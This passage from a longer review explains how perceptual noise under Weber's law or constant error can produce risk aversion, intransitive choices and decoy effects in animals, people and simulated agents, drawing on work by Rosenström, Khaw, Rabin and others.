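The formula also shows that the match is partly a coincidence of the usual design, in which the two chances add up to one. If one option gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 60%, the perfect-memory agent chooses the first option 65% of the time, while that option's share of the total rewards is 60%. An experimenter could use chances like these to test whether animals match the frequencies or recall single outcomes.

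### Animals that prefer the gamble

The most serious problem for the theory is the simplest choice, between a fixed amount and one that varies at even odds around the same mean. The theory predicts that the agent will be risk averse or close to indifferent, whatever the value of w. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies that report a preference for the variable amount, in pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchin monkeys, rhesus macaques, Siberian jays and people. They compiled the list to show that such results exist, so it doesn't show how common they are. No amount of proportional noise can produce these results in an agent that compares single draws, and constant noise would leave the agent indifferent.

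In *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) had pigeons and people learn the rewards of each option by experience. Both species took more risks for large rewards than for small ones. Ludvig and colleagues suggest that the largest and smallest rewards in the experiment carried extra weight in memory. That would make some outcomes more likely to come to mind than others, an effect that neither noise model includes.

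The surrounding trials also affected choices in an experiment that Houston and Wiesner reanalysed. Fourteen starlings chose between four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The other trials in the session always gave one pellet in the first treatment and seven in the second. The birds picked the fixed option about 51% of the time in the first treatment and 40% in the second. The original experimenters thought the birds saw four pellets as a gain in the first treatment and a loss in the second. Houston and Wiesner propose that the birds sometimes recalled the wrong kind of trial. If this happens in half of all draws and w is 0.2, the theory gives 51% and 48%. This reproduces the reversal, but the shift is much smaller than the one the birds showed, and the explanation needs an extra parameter.

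Some risk-taking may have nothing to do with perception. The energy budget rule explains it by what food is worth to the animal. Under this rule, a small bird whose average intake would leave it too weak to survive the night should choose the variable source, and a well-fed bird should choose the steady one. The evidence for this rule is also mixed. Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found that animals switched as the rule predicts. In a simulation, an agent with an energy reserve and a survival threshold can already have risk preferences before the programmer adds any noise.

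### The coefficient of variation

A rival account leaves out memory and predicts the strength of an animal's preference from the risky option's coefficient of variation. Elke Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004), in *Predicting risk sensitivity in humans and lower animals*, pooled experiments on birds and insects and found that the coefficient of variation predicted their choices far better than the variance did. The advantage was smaller in the pooled human data. But in two new experiments, people's sensitivity to risk was strongly proportional to the coefficient of variation when they learned about the options from experience.

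This fits proportional noise in one respect, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the variance by 100 but changes neither the coefficient of variation nor the proportional agent's choices. The two accounts differ in that w describes the animal, while the coefficient of variation describes the experiment and is the same for every animal in it. Rosenström and colleagues found that the theory's predictions often look roughly proportional to the coefficient of variation, because both rise steeply at first and then level off as the risky outcomes move apart. This approximation fails when the larger reward is rare and w is small.

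Scalar Utility Theory and an account based on the coefficient of variation can make different predictions about options with the same mean and coefficient of variation. A payoff of 6 or 14 at even odds has a mean of 10 and a coefficient of variation of 0.4, as do the two uneven options discussed earlier, 12 or 2 and 8 or 18. The account based on the coefficient of variation predicts that an animal will choose a sure 10 equally often against each of the three. Scalar Utility Theory with w = 0.25 predicts that it will choose the sure 10 55%, 44% and 60% of the time, respectively. In 2016, Rosenström and colleagues wrote that the two accounts had yet to be compared on existing data.

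### A test that needs no estimate of the noise

Rosenström and colleagues also proposed an experiment that tests the core of the theory without anyone having to know w. The experimenter first measures how often the animal chooses a sure 10 over a sure 5, and then how often it chooses a sure 10 over a sure 15. If these shares are q₅ and q₁₅, and the risky option pays 5 with probability p and 15 otherwise, the animal should choose a sure 10 over the risky option with probability

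p q₅ + (1 − p) q₁₅

With w = 0.25 and even odds, for example, shares of 96.3% and 13.4% imply a share of 54.8%. The prediction has to hold for every p. It also holds if the animal sometimes lapses and guesses, as long as it does so equally often in all three choices, because guessing changes both sides of the equation by the same amount.

The test checks whether animals store a risky option as a mixture of its outcomes and draw a single sample from it. It cannot distinguish constant from proportional noise, because the equation holds for noise of any size or shape. A failure would not count against Weber's law, but it would rule out the mechanism by which the law leads to risk aversion.

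Rosenström and colleagues knew of no one who had run this experiment, and Houston and Rosenström's review seven years later mentions no attempt. In *Two-dimensional reward evaluation in mice*, Nachev, Rivalan and Winter (2021) used the theory to model mice choosing between water dispensers that differed in volume and in how often they delivered water. They studied how the mice combined the two properties and did not run the three linked choices. The ants' results come closest to an answer. When the two variable amounts are equally likely, the equation allows the steady option a share above 75% only if the animal prefers the steady amount to the larger variable one, and it is hard to believe that a hungry ant prefers 0.55 molar sugar to 1.0 molar. Running all three choices on the same well-trained animals would settle whether the ants' result comes from how they decide or from their short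 training.

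## People choosing between small gambles and sure payments

People often refuse small bets that favour them. Many would turn down a coin toss that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, although the bet is worth $5 on average. Economists usually explain caution about money by diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar matters less the more money a person has. This explains caution about large risks but not small ones. Another explanation is perceptual error, where people want as much money as possible on average but judge the amounts on offer imprecisely.

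### Why the curved utility of wealth fails

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that anyone who refused small bets because of diminishing marginal utility would also have to refuse large bets on extremely good terms. Suppose a woman maximises the expected utility of her total wealth and, however rich she is, refuses a coin toss that loses $10 or wins $11. Let V be the utility of the last $10 she owns. Because she refuses, the next $11 must be worth at most V to her. Each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, so the last $10 of those $11 are worth at most 10/11 of V. She would still refuse the bet if she were $11 richer, so the $11 after that are also worth at most 10/11 of V. By the same reasoning, each later block of $11 is worth at most 10/11 of the previous block.

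These blocks add up to 11V, so no prize can be worth more than 11V to her. Losing $100 would take away more than 14V because, by the same reasoning, each $10 is worth more to her as she gets poorer. She must therefore refuse a coin toss that loses $100 on tails and wins a billion dollars on heads. The same argument applies if every sum is ten times as large, so someone who always refuses a coin toss that risks $100 to win $110 must also refuse one that risks $1,000 for any prize.

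Rabin's argument holds even if a person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. In another of his examples, a person refuses to risk $100 for $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If she has $340,000, she must also refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670.

Rabin's argument assumes that utility depends on total wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that expected utility of income does not have this problem. That reply leaves unexplained why people would value a $10 gain separately from the rest of their money. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to more general theories, so giving up expected utility does not necessarily avoid the problem either. Rabin favours an explanation based on loss aversion,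 a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### From noisy amounts to cautious choices

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, derive caution from noise instead. Their agent chooses between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. It knows p exactly but perceives the two amounts through logarithmic encoding, which makes its errors follow Weber's law:

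r_x = ln X + νε and r_c = ln C + νε

with a separate draw of ε for each. The agent does not take these percepts at face value. It also has a prior, a belief about which amounts are common, and it estimates each amount by averaging over everything that could have produced the percept. This is optimal decoding. Suppose that, under the prior, the logarithm of each amount is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the two amounts are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

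E[X | r_x] = exp((1 − β)μ + βr_x + (1 − β)τ²/2), where β = τ² / (τ² + ν²)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the percept is precise and falls as noise rises, so a noisier agent relies more on its prior. The formula for C is the same, with r_c in place of r_x.

An agent that wants as much money as possible on average takes the gamble when p·E[X | r_x] is greater than E[C | r_c]. The terms in μ and τ² appear on both sides and cancel. After taking logarithms, the rule is to gamble when

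r_x − r_c > (1/β) ln(1/p)

The difference r_x − r_c is normally distributed with mean ln(X/C) and variance 2ν², so the agent gambles with probability

Φ((ln(X/C) − (1/β) ln(1/p)) / (√2 ν))

The simulated decision-maker is indifferent between a gamble that pays X with probability p and a sure payment of C, choosing each half the time, when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent when X/C = 1/p, which is a smaller ratio whenever β is below 1.

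When p = 0.58 and β = 0.8, so that ν is half of τ, a fair gamble against a sure $10 pays $17.24, but this agent is indifferent only when the gamble pays $19.76, about 15% more. The difference arises because decoding compresses large amounts. Averaged on the logarithmic scale, the agent's estimate grows as the 0.8 power of the true amount, so it treats $17.24 as only 1.55 times as much as $10. Since a gamble's prize has to exceed the sure amount to be worth considering, the compression makes the gamble less attractive relative to the sure payment.

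More noise makes the agent both more random and more cautious. In the table, τ is 0.35 and the sure amount is $10:

| ν | β | Payoff for indifference | How often the agent accepts a fair gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.96 | $17.62 | 41% |
| 0.175 | 0.8 | $19.76 | 29% |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | $29.73 | 14% |

Noise alone would not make agents risk-averse in this task. An agent that compared its percepts directly would behave as if β were 1 and would be indifferent at the fair payoff. So would an agent that put proportional noise on each amount, multiplied the gamble's percept by p and took the larger result. In the foraging models, by contrast, risk aversion came from recalling one outcome at a time. A modeller who wants risk-averse agents in this task has to program the decoding as well as the noise.

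The preference reverses for losses. The compression makes a large possible loss seem less bad than it is, so an agent with β = 0.8 is indifferent between losing $10 for certain and a 58% chance of losing $19.76, which costs $11.46 on average. Experiments have often found this reversal. The reversal also explains why people's choices can depend on whether the experimenter describes the same final amounts as gains or losses.

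Khaw and colleagues present their model as an answer to Rabin's paradox. It explains why the risk premium need not vanish as stakes shrink, but the simple version does not explain why people refuse Rabin's coin tosses. When a bet has equal chances of a gain and a loss, and the agent has the same prior for both, it decodes both amounts the same way and accepts whenever the gain seems larger. With ν = 0.175, it would accept a toss that wins $110 or loses $100 about 65% of the time. To make it refuse, the modeller has to give it different priors for gains and losses. The researchers show that suitable priors exist, but leave open whether people plausibly have them.

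### The same derivation with constant noise

Now let the agent perceive X + σε and C + σε, and let its prior for each amount be normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, all in dollars. Optimal decoding again mixes the percept with the prior mean:

E[X | r_x] = (1 − β)μ + βr_x, where β = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The agent gambles when p((1 − β)μ + βr_x) is greater than (1 − β)μ + βr_c. Here μ does not cancel, because the left side multiplies it by p and the right side does not. Setting the percepts to their average values and solving for X gives the point of indifference:

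X = C/p + μ(1 − β)(1 − p) / (βp)

The first term is the fair payoff. The second does not depend on C, and is $2.53 when p = 0.58, β = 0.8 and the prior mean is $14.

A third type of agent calculates the gamble's average payoff, pX, exactly and adds noise only when comparing it with the sure payment, C. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, calls this late noise, as opposed to early noise, which affects the amounts themselves. The agent gambles with probability Φ((pX − C) / (√2 σ)), which is one half when pX = C. Its choices are random but risk-neutral. Economists usually make such an agent risk-averse by adding a curved utility function, whose parameter is separate from the noise.

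The table shows the payoff each agent requires for a 58% chance to be as attractive as the sure amount:

| Sure amount | Noise added to computed value | Constant noise, decoded | Logarithmic encoding, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.72 | $4.26 | $1.98 |
| $10 | $17.24 | $19.78 | $19.76 |
| $100 | $172.41 | $174.95 | $197.57 |

Constant noise and Weber's law both produce caution about small gambles, so this caution is not a sign of Weber's law. Logarithmic encoding differs from constant noise in being scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying both amounts by the same factor leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The constant-noise agent, by contrast, demands about two and a half times the fair payoff when the stake is $1, but only 1.5% more than the fair payoff when the stake is $100.

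This comparison assumes that the prior stays the same. If an agent sees only large stakes for a while and its prior mean rises in proportion, the fixed sum rises too, and the difference between the models can disappear. An experimenter therefore has to mix small and large stakes in the same session.

### Twenty students and a 58% chance

Khaw and colleagues asked 20 students at Columbia University to choose between a gamble and a sure payment. Each student made several hundred choices in random order. The sure payment was one of six amounts from $5.55 to $31.40. The gamble's prize was between one and four times the sure payment, and the probability of winning it was always 0.58. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would judge the gambles intuitively instead of doing arithmetic. They do not expect people to confuse a sure $20 with a sure $22, so the model applies only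 when people estimate.

The students' choices were nearly scale-invariant. The curves of gambling frequency against X/C nearly coincided for the six sure amounts, although the curve for $31.40 was flatter. A constant-noise agent with a prior mean of $14 would have demanded a premium of 26% over the fair payoff when the sure amount was $5.55, but only 5% when it was $31.40.

On the pooled data, the evidence also favoured a single curve with two parameters over six separate curves with 12 in total, by a factor of more than 400,000. Most of that advantage came from the penalty for extra parameters, since the separate curves predicted held-out choices slightly better. But when the researchers fitted each student individually, the single curve predicted held-out choices far better, and the overall comparison favoured it for 19 of the 20 students.

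The range of stakes was modest, and the pattern may not hold beyond it. In an earlier experiment by Holt and Laury, people became more cautious as real payoffs grew, but their choices hardly changed when hypothetical payoffs grew by a factor of up to 90.

The model also outperformed conventional models with the same number of parameters, in which the agent has a curved utility of gains and adds noise of constant size to that utility. When each student had separate parameters, the model was better supported than the best of these by a factor of more than 10²⁶. This is strong evidence against constant noise at the final stage but weaker evidence for optimal decoding, because an agent that values gains as x^β and then multiplies each option's value by a lognormal error produces exactly the same choice probabilities. As with discrimination experiments, choices alone can't show whether the curvature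 comes from correcting for noise or was there already.

Another problem is that Khaw and colleagues' prior treats X and C as independent. They say they chose amounts that gave little information about each other, but X was always between one and four times C. If every combination appeared equally often, the logarithms of the two amounts had a correlation of 0.8. An agent that had learned this would expect the prize to be about twice the sure amount, and would correct its percepts towards that ratio. With ν = 0.175, and normal distributions as an approximation, it would be indifferent at a ratio of about 1.65, which is below the fair ratio of 1.72, so it would be slightly risk-seeking. The model predicts risk aversion only if people keep using a more general prior and ignore the structure of the experiment.

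### Are noisier people more cautious?

The best argument for the model is that a single number, ν, controls both how random a person's choices are and how much extra they demand for taking a risk. Under conventional models, there is no reason to expect the two to be correlated.

Khaw and colleagues estimated two quantities for each of 19 students, after leaving out one whose choices clearly depended on the stakes. The first was the steepness of the student's choice curve, which falls as choices become more random. The second was the probability of winning that a risk-neutral person would have to assign to the gamble to be indifferent at the same point as the student. In the model this is p^(1/β), where p is the actual probability of winning, so an agent with β = 0.8 treats a 58% chance as if it were 51%. Students with flatter curves generally had lower implied probabilities. The correlation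 was strong, but both quantities come from the same fitted curve, so an error in one can carry over to the other.

Khaw and colleagues cite a replication by Garcia and others that measured noise separately by also having participants compare numbers of dots. People who were less precise with dots chose more randomly between gambles and were more risk averse. This links risk-taking to performance on a task that involves no risk, although people who are precise with dots may also differ in other ways.

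Experiments that distract people give the theory mixed support. Several found that people avoid risk more while remembering letters or numbers, as the theory predicts if distraction increases ν. Another found that the extra load made choices more random but had little effect on risk aversion. That experiment measured risk aversion using one of the conventional models that had fitted the Columbia data poorly, so it is hard to say how much its result counts against the theory.

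More noise need not make people more cautious. In one version of the theory, the brain adjusts its precision to the range of amounts it expects, so ν grows in proportion to τ and β stays the same. A wider range of payoffs would then make choices more random without changing the point of indifference. A modeller who varies ν but keeps the prior fixed assumes that this adjustment does not happen.

### Bids depend on the stakes

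The same researchers, Khaw, Li and Woodford, later found in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) that risk attitudes do depend on the stakes when people have to name a price. In the experiment, 28 students used a slider to say how much they would pay for a gamble, or to avoid one that could only lose them money. The amounts ran from $5.55 to $22.20 and the probabilities from 5% to 95%, and each gamble came up eight times. To give the students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers picked one trial at random and ran an auction against a random computer bid.

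The students typically bid more than the average payoff for gains with a probability of 10% or less, and less than the average payoff when the probability was 30% or more. Their bids also tended to fall relative to the average payoff as the amount rose, most steeply when the probability was small. At a probability of 20%, they were risk-seeking for small gains and risk-averse for larger ones.

The same noise can produce choices that are scale-invariant and bids that are not. In a choice, the agent decodes the prize X and the sure amount C in the same way, so the compression affects both and only their ratio matters. In a bid, the agent sees only X. If it knows the probability p of winning and can set the slider exactly, it bids p·E[X | r_x], which grows as X^β with β < 1. Doubling the prize then less than doubles the bid, although it would double the sure amount that makes the agent indifferent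 in a choice. A modeller who fits an agent to people's bids and then has it make choices, or the reverse, should therefore expect errors.

The full model adds noise to the perceived probability and the slider response, and lets the agent perceive a prize less precisely when it is unlikely. With three noise parameters, it fitted the median responses better than several versions of prospect theory, the standard descriptive theory in which people distort both amounts and probabilities. The evidence favoured it over the best of them by a factor of 17 billion. The medians represent an artificial average person, so the comparison doesn't establish that the model describes most individuals better.

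Weber's law contributed least to this success. When Khaw and colleagues removed the noise in the perceived payoff, the evidence against the reduced model was a factor of only 21, compared with more than 10¹⁶⁶ when they removed the noise in the perceived probability. When the odds vary a lot between gambles, how an agent perceives probabilities may matter much more than which error model it uses for money.

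The 2022 study could also distinguish between two accounts of noise that the earlier study could not. When p never changes, an agent that calculates the average payoff exactly, recalls it with logarithmic noise and then decodes it makes the same choices as one that misperceives the payoff. Noise added after the calculation leaves an agent risk-neutral only if the agent takes the noisy value at face value. The 2022 study varied p and X independently, so the two accounts made different predictions, and the data strongly favoured separate noise in p and X.

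### Later replications and tasks without risk

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Khaw and colleagues report that two later studies with similar designs, Frydman and Jin (2022) and Barretto-García and others (2023), replicated scale invariance in choices. The 2023 study also replicated the link between randomness and risk aversion across people.

Researchers have also recently tested whether these biases have much to do with risk. Oprea had people value both a chance p of receiving an amount X and a certain payment of the fraction p of X. The second task involves no risk, yet people overvalued small fractions and undervalued large ones about as much as they did with the gambles. Vieider (2023) found parallel biases in choices. These results would be expected if the errors arise when people combine two numbers. However, participants who did not notice that the second task involved no chance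 would also answer both tasks alike, which weakens the comparison.

Experience seems to reduce the biases. Khaw and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Oprea and Vieider in which people's valuations moved closer to the average payoff after they had watched several draws from a gamble. More precise information about the odds would explain that change, but a fixed taste for risk would not. When Enke and Graeber described the odds in a more complicated way, people became less certain of their answers and their biases grew.

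### When a curved value function earns more

In these models the agent corrects for noise that enters before it calculates. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues asked what an agent should do about noise that enters later, when it can no longer correct for it. Their simulated agent chooses between two gambles by comparing internal values, and the comparison has noise of constant size. They divided amounts and probabilities into ten intervals each and used an optimiser to find the internal values that earned the most money.

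The best internal values were the true ones when there was no noise, but with noise, the best functions for both amounts and probabilities rose steeply at first and then flattened out. An agent with these curved functions sometimes ranks two gambles wrongly, but it gains more from telling apart gambles that are both worth little.

For example, suppose two gambles have average payoffs of 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise can easily hide the difference of 0.05. If the agent takes square roots of the amounts and the probabilities, the internal values become 0.2 and 0.3, and the difference doubles. For payoffs of 0.64 and 0.81, the square roots shrink the difference from 0.17 to 0.1. The agent can still make better choices overall because low values are much more common. When amounts and probabilities are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 60% of gambles have an average payoff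 below 0.25, and only 15% have one above 0.5.

The result requires a limit on the internal values. Juechems and colleagues kept them between 0 and 1, on the grounds that neurons have finite firing rates. Without a limit, an agent could make constant noise negligible by multiplying all its values by a large number, and would have no reason to distort them. A programmer who gives an agent constant noise in utility should therefore decide whether its utilities have a maximum before asking which utility function is best.

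People also took part in two online experiments, with 100 participants in each. One group received the outcome of the gamble they chose, while the other always received the gamble's average payoff, so their choices carried no risk. The fitted value function was curved in both groups. This supports the idea that curvature need not reflect a dislike of risk, but the analysis included only the 167 participants who clearly performed better than chance. It therefore left out many of the noisiest participants, for whom the theory predicts the most curvature.

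The two groups did differ in how they treated probabilities. Those who received the average payoff compressed probabilities as they compressed amounts. Those who faced real risk overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones in the first experiment, where both options were uncertain, and did the opposite in the second, where one option was always a sure amount. Juechems and colleagues explain the difference by adding a dislike of unpredictable outcomes to the agent's goals. They argue that noise in encoding cannot explain it, because both groups saw the same numbers. The difference between the groups conflicts with Oprea's finding that the biases are nearly the same with and without risk. However, people chose between gambles in Juechems and colleagues' experiments and put a value on them in Oprea's, and the 2022 study found that this alone can change how cautious people appear.

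## Agents whose choices look inconsistent: added options and broken rankings

Economists usually ask only that a rational agent's choices be consistent. If it prefers B to A and C to B, it should prefer C to A, a property called transitivity. Adding an option plainly worse than A should also not change whether it prefers A or B. People break both rules, and so can simulated agents with perceptual error. Most of these inconsistencies come from the decision rule, and few depend on whether the error is constant or proportional.

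### Cups of coffee and semiorders

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce pointed out that limited perception is enough to break transitivity. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups that range from one lump to five in steps of a hundredth of a lump. Nobody can taste a difference that small, so this person is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first cup to the last. Luce used the term semiorder for this kind of ranking, in which preference is transitive but indifference is not.

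An agent that ignores every difference up to its JND has a semiorder. If the JND is 1 and the options pay 10, 10.8 and 11.6, the agent is indifferent between 10 and 10.8 and between 10.8 and 11.6, yet prefers 11.6 to 10. An agent with a Weber fraction of 10% treats these three options in exactly the same way. It prefers b to a when b > a(1 + k), which is the same condition as

ln b − ln a > ln(1 + k)

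so a ratio threshold is a fixed threshold on the logarithmic scale. Both kinds of threshold therefore produce semiorders, and they differ only in where the indifference falls. The agent with the fixed threshold distinguishes 100 from 108, and the agent with the ratio threshold does not. Between 1 and 1,000 there is room for 999 steps of one JND with the fixed threshold, but only 72 with the ratio threshold.

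A trader could exploit either agent if it accepts every swap that leaves it indifferent. The trader offers 10.8 for the agent's 11.6, then 10 for the 10.8, then charges a fee to swap the 10 back for 11.6. An agent with noise instead of a threshold is harder to exploit. With w = 0.1, it chooses 10.8 over 10 in 71% of cases, 11.6 over 10.8 in 69%, and 11.6 over 10 in 85%, so it would accept both bad swaps, offered once each, only 9% of the time. An experimenter who recorded a preference only when the agent chose one amount at least 75% of the time would find a semiorder, although the agent favours the larger amount in every pair.

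### Strong stochastic transitivity

A noisy agent's preferences show up as choice frequencies, so transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Suppose the agent chooses b over a at least half the time, and c over b at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose c over a at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose c over a at least as often as it chooses b over a or c over b, whichever is more frequent.

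When every option is a sure amount, agents with constant or proportional noise satisfy the strong version. Accuracy rises with the difference between two amounts under constant noise and with their ratio under proportional noise, and both are larger between the two extremes than between neighbours. Agents can violate the strong version if noise grows faster than magnitude, as it seemed to in Pallas's long-tongued bats. With a standard deviation of x²/4, for example, an agent chooses 2 over 1 in 83% of cases and 4 over 2 in 69%, but 4 over 1 in only 77%, because its percept of 4 is so imprecise. It still picks the larger amount more than half the time in every pair, so the weak version holds.

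Risky options can break the strong version under either noise model. Rosenström and colleagues prove this for Scalar Utility Theory, in which an agent with proportional noise recalls one outcome of each option and takes the larger. In their example, option a pays 3, 10 or 15 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, option b always pays 5, and option c always pays 6. The table also includes an agent with constant noise, set to match the proportional noise at a payoff of 5, and an agent with no noise.

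| Agent | Chooses b over a (%) | Chooses c over b (%) | Chooses c over a (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Constant noise, σ = 1.25 | 52 | 71 | 58 |
| Proportional noise, w = 0.25 | 56 | 70 | 60 |

All three agents choose c over a less often than c over b, so all three violate strong stochastic transitivity. The violation is largest without noise, so perceptual error can't be the cause. Rosenström and colleagues attribute it to the skew of option a. Raising the sure payment from 5 to 6 makes agents choose it much more often over an option that pays 5, but hardly more often over a, because 5 already beats a remembered 3 most of the time and 6 still loses to a remembered 10 or 15.

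A less skewed gamble can remove the violation. When a pays 3 or 6 at even odds, Rosenström and colleagues find that the agent chooses c over a 73% of the time. This satisfies strong transitivity, because the rates for the other two pairs are lower, at 61% and 70%. But the result depends on the agent being fairly imprecise. A more precise agent, with w = 0.1, would look less rational, because it would choose c over b 90% of the time and c over a only 75%.

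Averaging several memories does not quickly restore consistency either. Option a has the highest average of the original three, 6.3. An agent with w = 0.25 that averaged ten draws per option would choose a over c somewhat more than half the time and c over b about 95% of the time, but a over b only about 80% of the time. Ten-draw averages still vary much more for a than for a sure payment. All three figures approach 100% only with a very large number of draws.

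An agent that compares a single draw from each option can violate even the weak version. Suppose option A pays 2, 4 or 9, option B pays 1, 6 or 8, and option C pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability. Each option averages 5. An agent without noise chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 5/9. Mathematicians call such sets nontransitive dice. The preferences remain circular under moderate noise of either kind. The three probabilities are 54%, 55% and 55% with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, and 53%, 54% and 56% with Weber noise of w = 0.1.

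It is unclear whether real animals behave like this. Rosenström and colleagues cite studies in which starlings respected strong transitivity or related principles, and far more in which people violated them. They advise experimenters to work out what the theory predicts for the options they are testing before drawing conclusions about rationality, since it is easy to construct examples either way.

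### Decoys

Suppose someone can choose between a 40% chance of $25 and a 30% chance of $33, worth $10 and $9.90 on average. If a 40% chance of $22 is also available, nobody has a reason to take it, because the $25 gamble offers the same odds and a larger prize. Yet people tend to choose the $25 gamble more often with this decoy than with a decoy that is plainly worse than the $33 gamble, such as a 25% chance of $33. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. They call the gamble that is plainly better than the decoy the target, and the other one the competitor.

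The example comes from Hao and Lewis's *Ethical choice reversals* (2024), which reports that researchers have found such effects in monkeys and slime moulds as well as people. But Hao and Lewis also cite work on consumer choices in which the effect often failed to appear when people saw pictures or tasted drinks instead of reading numbers.

Neither error model explains the attraction effect by itself. If an agent forms a separate noisy estimate of each option's value and chooses the highest, adding an option cannot make it choose any existing option more often. The new option's resemblance to an existing one also makes no difference, because the agent compares only overall values. This holds for constant noise, proportional noise and any other noise that is independent between options.

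In *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated agent a noisy ranking of the gambles' features, such as which prize is larger, in addition to a noisy estimate of each gamble's value. To earn the most from this information, the agent has to let the decoy influence its choice between the other two gambles.

Choosing the target makes sense because being better than another option is evidence that an option is good. Suppose an agent knows only that the target is better than the decoy, and the values of all three options are independent draws from the same distribution. Three rankings are then equally likely, and the target is above the competitor in two of them, so choosing the target is right two-thirds of the time. This habit has no benefit in the laboratory, where experimenters deliberately make the target and the competitor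 about equally valuable. It helps with ordinary options, when the agent doesn't know that the two are about equal.

The same agent reproduces two other well-known patterns. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when adding a third option makes it the middle one. In the similarity effect, an option becomes less popular when the added option closely resembles it.

### The noise in the decoy model

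In *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chang and Howes (2020) rebuilt the model with an agent that learns by trial and error which information to gather. The agent can calculate a gamble's average payoff, compare two prizes or two probabilities, or stop and choose. Each calculation or comparison carries a small penalty. Calculations have Gaussian noise of constant variance, and each comparison has a fixed chance of returning a random answer, regardless of how far apart the two numbers are.

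After three million training samples, the agent that could use both kinds of information earned more than agents restricted to one kind, at every level of noise. It showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects with a single set of parameters. Its calculation errors had a standard deviation of 4, compared with a typical gamble's value of about 10, and its comparisons failed 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues adjusted the parameters until the pattern matched people's choices, and they do not claim that their model fits better than others.

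The attraction effect grew when calculations became noisier and shrank when comparisons became noisier. It also shrank when the penalty for gathering information increased, because the agent then gathered less. Chen and colleagues connect this second result to experiments in which time pressure weakened the effect in people.

With proportional noise in the calculations, the decoy should still influence the agent, but its influence should change differently with the stakes. In a simplified version of the model, suppose the agent expects values to be normally distributed around $10 with a standard deviation of $5, and knows for certain that the target is better than the decoy. It calculates $10 for the target, $10 for the competitor and $8.80 for the decoy, with an error of $4 each time. Its best estimate is then $11.54 for the target and still $10 for the competitor. If the error were $1,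 its best estimate for the target would be $10.25.

If every amount is multiplied by ten, including what the agent expects, but the noise stays at $4, the estimate of the target rises only from $100 to $100.12, so the decoy has almost no influence. If the noise also grows tenfold, as Weber's law implies, the estimate rises to $115.36, and the decoy matters as much as before. This is an inference from a simplified model, not a simulation result, but it suggests a simple experiment. At high stakes, decoys should lose their effect if the noise is constant and keep it if the noise is proportional.

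Applying Weber's law to the comparisons would change the model too. An agent that perceives prizes with w = 0.1 ranks $25 above $22 correctly 82% of the time, and $25 above $15 almost every time. A decoy very close to the target would therefore have little effect, because the agent would often rank the two wrongly. A far worse decoy would also have little effect, because the agent can tell from its calculations alone that the target is better. The effect should be strongest somewhere in between, at a certain ratio of prizes if the noise is proportional, or a certain dollar difference if it is constant. These predictions about decoys are also inferences.

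### Do people who reverse earn more?

Hao and Lewis gave 150 students ten pairs of questions about gambles. Both questions in a pair offered the same two main gambles plus a decoy, which was worse than the first gamble in one question and worse than the second in the other. The target was the main gamble that the decoy was designed to be worse than. A student who chose the target both times had reversed their preference between the main gambles.

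Random error also makes people switch between two similar gambles, but it should take them away from the target as often as towards it. Most of the students' answers did not change. When the decoy was worse in one respect, 66% of the switches went towards the target, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 72%. For control decoys that were worse than both gambles, the figure was 45%, close to the 50% expected from noise alone.

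Students who reversed more often chose gambles with a higher average payoff. By the fitted line, a student who reversed 20 percentage points more often chose gambles worth about 12 cents more, where the average was $9.83. Hao and Lewis think this fits the claim by Howes and colleagues that reversals are a sign of good decision-making, though they call their analysis exploratory and did not plan it in advance.

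This is weaker support than it seems, because the two main gambles were worth nearly the same. Students could lose much value only by choosing a decoy, which they did in more than 10% of cases. Choosing a decoy lowers a student's average payoff and stops that pair of questions from counting as a reversal. Careless students would therefore earn less and show fewer reversals, even if decoys provided no useful information. A better test would use main gambles of clearly different value and check whether people who respond to decoys pick the better one more often.

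In another experiment, 51 students chose between rescue plans with the same numbers as the gambles, such as a 40% chance of saving 25 people. They reversed about as often as people did with the gambles, but those who reversed more did not choose better plans. Hao and Lewis suggest that the students were already too close to the best possible score for a relationship to show. We would also expect no relationship here if the one in the gambles came mainly from people choosing decoys, since the students had little room to make that mistake.

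### Discounting whatever loses the comparison

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, found that people can be led to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even when every option is certain. Participants watched a series of paired bars, one on the left and one on the right, and then said which side had been taller on average. The researchers explain the results by selective integration, a model in which the agent adds up the heights on each side but counts only part of the shorter bar in each pair.

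Take three options with the same three heights in different orders:

| Option | First bar | Second bar | Third bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| B | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 120 | 60 |

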